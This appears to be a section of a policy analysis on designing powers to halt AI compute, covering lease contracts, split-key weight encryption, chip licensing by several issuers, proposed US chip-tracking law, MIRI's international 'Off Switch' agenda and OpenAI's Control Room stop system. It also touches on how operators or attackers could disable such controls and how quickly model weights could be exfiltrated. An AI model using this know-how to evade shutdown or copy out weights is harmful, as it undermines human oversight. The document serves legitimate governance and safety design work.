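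## Arrange a power to halt that cannot become a power to command

Someone who designs a data center, drafts a contract for one or writes a law about AI compute can choose who gets which power over it. The aim here is to let a party stop misuse without giving it the use of the machines, and to make its refusal a poor threat. The available tools change the powers to halt, redirect and copy in different ways:

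| Arrangement | Halting | Redirecting the hardware | Copying the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Slower and more expensive for the supplier | Slower and less profitable | Forbidden but still possible |
| Separate owner, operator and developer | More parties can do it | The owner needs the operator's help | Harder for the owner; the operator may still manage it |
| Several approvals to unlock the weights | Approvers can keep a model from starting | No change | Takes several people acting together |
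| Chips that need a license from one issuer | The issuer can do it alone | No change | No change |
| Chips that need licenses from several issuers | Takes a group of issuers | No change | No change |
| A developer's own stop system | Faster for the developer | No change | Less time for a model to leak data |

### Contracts that make a halt slow and unprofitable

A contract can delay what a landlord gains by taking its chips back from a tenant, or remove the gain altogether.

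In the earlier example, the tenant lost compute because it got 90 days' notice but needed 120 days to move. The notice period should be at least as long as the tenant needs to replace the compute. The parties should review it regularly, because replacement takes longer when chips are scarce, which is also when a landlord most wants its chips back.

The contract should also limit the reasons for taking the machines back early. Musk's condition for Colossus 1, harm to humanity, is too vague. A safer clause would name specific events, such as a court order or a confirmed theft of weights, and let an arbitrator decide within a few days whether one had happened. The machines would keep running until the ruling.

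A few days could be too long to wait in an emergency, so the owner might keep a right to suspend work immediately. The contract could then bar the owner from using the idle chips, renting them out or charging for them until the arbitrator ruled. A 90-day suspension of everything Anthropic rents from SpaceX would, on those terms, cost SpaceX about $9.3 billion at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month. An owner that believed its tenant was dangerous might accept that cost, but one that wanted the chips for its own model would gain nothing by suspending the work.

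None of this removes the owner's technical ability to shut off or reuse the machines, and an order under the Defense Production Act could free the owner from paying damages. A clause against reading the weights is even weaker, because the tenant may never learn that someone broke it.

### Separate the owner, the operator and the developer

At Colossus 1, SpaceX is apparently the owner, the operator and a competitor. If an independent company ran the machines under a contract with both sides, SpaceX could not load Grok without that company's help.

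The independent operator would still have the passwords, so it could redirect the chips itself. The owner and tenant could prevent this by requiring two administrators from different companies to approve any change to who may run jobs. If each company had an independent 5% chance of going along with a wrongful takeover, there would be a 0.25% chance that both did. Encrypting the work while it runs would keep the operator from reading the weights.

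Separation fails if the companies merge, if one depends on the other for most of its revenue, or if one government can give orders to both. It protects the tenant against redirection, but the tenant has to pay another company's markup and faces another possible veto.

### Require several people to unlock the weights

A developer can also split the key that decrypts its stored weights into shares, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. A chosen number of shares can rebuild the key, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

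In the simplest version, any two of three shares are enough to recover the key. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets one point on the line. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 4 at each step, the three people get the heights 11, 15 and 19 at steps 1, 2 and 3. Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7. One person can't narrow down the key, because a line can be drawn from a single point to any possible key. Real systems use very large numbers, arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, and curves instead of lines when recovering the key takes more than two shares.

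Suppose a thief has an independent 2% chance each year of compromising any one person. If five people each have the whole key, the thief has about a 10% chance of getting it in a year. If the key is split among them and the thief needs three of the five shares, the chance is less than 0.01%.

The number of shares required also determines who can block access. If unlocking the weights takes three of five shares, any three holders can unlock them or block access by refusing. A group that can block access can therefore also copy the model, if it has the encrypted file. If unlocking takes four shares, two holders can block access but can't unlock anything. A developer could then keep three shares and give one each to two outside bodies. It would need at least one of them to start the model somewhere new, and the two together could refuse but couldn't decrypt the weights themselves.

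Five people who answer to the same chief executive provide little protection, because one order could reach them all. Once the holders have unlocked the weights for a running service, outside holders can't stop that service by withholding their shares. Under a four-of-five rule, losing two shares would make the locked copy permanently useless.

### Chips that stop unless someone renews a license

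Contracts and shared keys depend on the companies that use them. Some researchers want to put the power to halt into the chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), include such hardware controls in their survey of ways to stop dangerous AI work. They cite earlier proposals from two policy research organizations, the Center for a New American Security and RAND. A licensing scheme could work like this:

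1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity, a protected counter and the issuer's public key, which lets the chip check the issuer's signature but not forge it.
2. The first license sets the counter to a fixed running time, such as 30 days.
3. Before the time runs out, the chip produces a request that contains its identity and a new random number.
4. The issuer checks who owns the chip and whether a halt is in force. If it approves, it signs a license for that chip and that random number.
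5. The chip checks the signature and the number, so nobody can reuse an old license or move it to another chip. It then resets the counter.
6. If no valid license arrives, the counter reaches zero and the chip stops or slows down.

Someone could carry the request and the license on a portable drive, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection. The issuer would have no account on the machine and would learn nothing about the work, so it could only stop the chip.

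That is true only if the license covers nothing but running time. If the issuer could add conditions, such as a list of approved software, it would be deciding what the chips do. Whoever can update the chip's internal software is a bigger concern, because an update could change the license rules or send data out. The rules for approving updates therefore need to be at least as strict as those for renewing licenses.

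Shorter licenses make a halt faster. If chips renew 30-day licenses on staggered dates, a refusal to renew stops half of them within 15 days and the rest within 30. With one-day licenses, a refusal would stop them all within a day, but so would any day-long fault at the issuer.

**One issuer or several.** A single issuer of chip licenses could make one of the strongest threats in this field, because a developer couldn't escape by moving to other chips that needed the same license. If a halt would cost the developer $10 billion and it saw a 5% chance that the issuer would refuse to renew, it would be better off accepting any demand that cost less than $500 million.

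A scheme with several issuers makes this harder. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing for a bad reason and an 80% chance of refusing when there is a real danger:

| Rule for renewal | Refusals needed to stop the chip | Chance of a wrongful halt | Chance of a halt in real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One issuer only | 1 | 5% | 80% |
| Any one of five signs | 5 | Almost zero | 33% |
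| Any three of five sign | 3 | 0.1% | 94% |
| All five sign | 1 | 23% | Over 99.9% |

The three-of-five rule is better than a single issuer at both preventing wrongful halts and stopping real dangers. If one of the five threatened to refuse, it would have no leverage, because the other four could renew the license without it. To gain leverage, three issuers would have to conspire and agree on what to demand.

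The result depends on the issuers being independent. If one government could give orders to three of them, it could make the threat alone. If all five relied on the same mistaken report, they might all refuse.

Licensing also does nothing about chips already in use that lack the mechanism. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated hardware controls on chip use "low" in readiness, meaning that not even working prototypes existed. They gave their highest rating for readiness to controls installed at the data center, such as kill switches for its chips. An operator can disable those controls more easily, so they need inspectors.

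### The objection that an off switch is a target

An attacker who found a flaw in the license mechanism might stop every chip with that flaw. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made this objection in August 2025, arguing in the post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that hackers and hostile states would exploit any control built into the hardware. He compared such controls to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption hardware that would have given officials spare keys. He also rejected a comparison with phones that their owners can wipe remotely, because the owner chooses to use that feature and controls it.

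The objection is strongest against a single master key. If a chip needs three signatures, a thief with one issuer's key can neither stop it nor forge a license for it. But more issuers wouldn't help if the flaw were in the part of the chip that checks licenses, since the attacker could bypass the issuers and might be able to do more than stop the chips.

China's public objection concerns who would control such a switch. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The agency pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. From Beijing's perspective, an American license issuer would have a veto over Chinese data centers. A Chinese seat among the issuers would answer part of that complaint, though China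 would still have to trust hardware designed in America. Chinese buyers could also move to domestic chips, which the switch wouldn't control.

Nvidia has since become more willing to track its chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor chips across data center locations. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee in written testimony (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that the tool was a way to detect and prevent smuggling and that no company could stop smuggling alone. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reported that Nvidia would make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers.

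### What Congress is considering

The chip security bill before Congress is also about tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported advanced chips have a mechanism for verifying whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. The department could choose on-site audits or "ping" checks, in which a trusted server estimates how far away a chip is from the time it takes to reply.

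This bill would not require anyone to get permission to keep a chip running, but it would make a later halt easier to carry out, because officials would know where more of the chips were. Rehman criticized it for requiring only "periodic" audits, since an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

Whether the mechanisms would work is also in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

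In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law, but its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators would add it to their version along with two related measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His committee questioned Huang that day about chips smuggled into China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Negotiators were due to release the defense bill's final text later in the month.

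### What an international halt would require

A chip license could be one part of a larger plan. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI research agenda, proposes that governments build an "Off Switch" before anyone agrees to use it. The Off Switch would consist of the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development and use everywhere, possibly for decades.

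The later MIRI paper breaks such a halt into parts and rates how ready each was. A "high" rating means no technical hurdle remained, and "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort.

| What governments would have to do | Example | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Track shipments and inspect data centers | High |
| Find chips that someone has hidden or moved | Location checks built into the chip | Low |
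| Limit new chips | Shut factories in a way that rivals can verify | High |
| Control how people use existing chips | Monitoring and kill switches at data centers | High |
| Keep models from spreading | Protect weights against theft | Medium |
| Slow progress that needs few chips | Watch AI research for banned work | Medium |

Shutting chip factories gives enforcers less power than any other measure. Satellites and electricity data could confirm that a factory was idle without access to any company's machines or models. But the chips already installed would keep working, so a shutdown could slow AI development without stopping a dangerous model that already existed.

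Barnett and Scher assume that a "legitimate authority" gives the order, and name the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of countries as examples. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can block a decision, which would make the switch hard to abuse but also hard to use. The US government could act quickly, but it might stop its rivals' compute and leave its own running, which would give it the only advanced AI in operation without seizing any chips.

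The agenda recognizes this problem and suggests a treaty that binds every member equally. It argues that a jointly built switch carries less risk of authoritarian control than other routes to a global halt, but still rates the risk of a bad and lasting political outcome as medium, compared with high for a US national project to lead in AI. Its open research questions include which body should hold this very strong veto and how to protect it from an illegitimate takeover or a hostile AI.

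### A fast switch in the developer's own hands

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system the company has built to stop models on its research computers. The system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, including output used to train and evaluate other models, and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the output stops too, so disabling it would not let a model keep producing output.

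OpenAI employees make the decision. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported a company rule that staff halt a flagged process if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule still applies, up to 30 minutes and 35 seconds could pass between an alert and a halt, not much less than the 37 minutes it could take to copy out a model the size of Kimi K3 over a fast connection.

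OpenAI's staff could use Control Room to stop a model that misbehaves, and perhaps an employee who misuses one. It doesn't constrain the company itself, because those staff answer to leaders who could decide not to use it, restart the job afterward or change the system. OpenAI's policy on severe risks is its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the April 2025 version, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. The framework also commits OpenAI to halting development of a model that reaches a critical level of risk until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune described the framework as a voluntary commitment, although the EU's AI Act requires leading developers to have such a policy.

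An outside body could hold the same switch without any access to the models. Suppose a government safety institute could stop one OpenAI job for 72 hours, and only a second, independent body could extend the halt. The institute would gain no computing capacity and no weights. It could threaten to delay that job by at most three days, which would win only small concessions from OpenAI.

OpenAI could still try to disconnect the institute. Control Room's rule for its own failures suggests stopping the output whenever the institute's link goes dead. The institute would also need enough information about the jobs to know when to act, and inspectors who could confirm that OpenAI hadn't removed the rule from the software.
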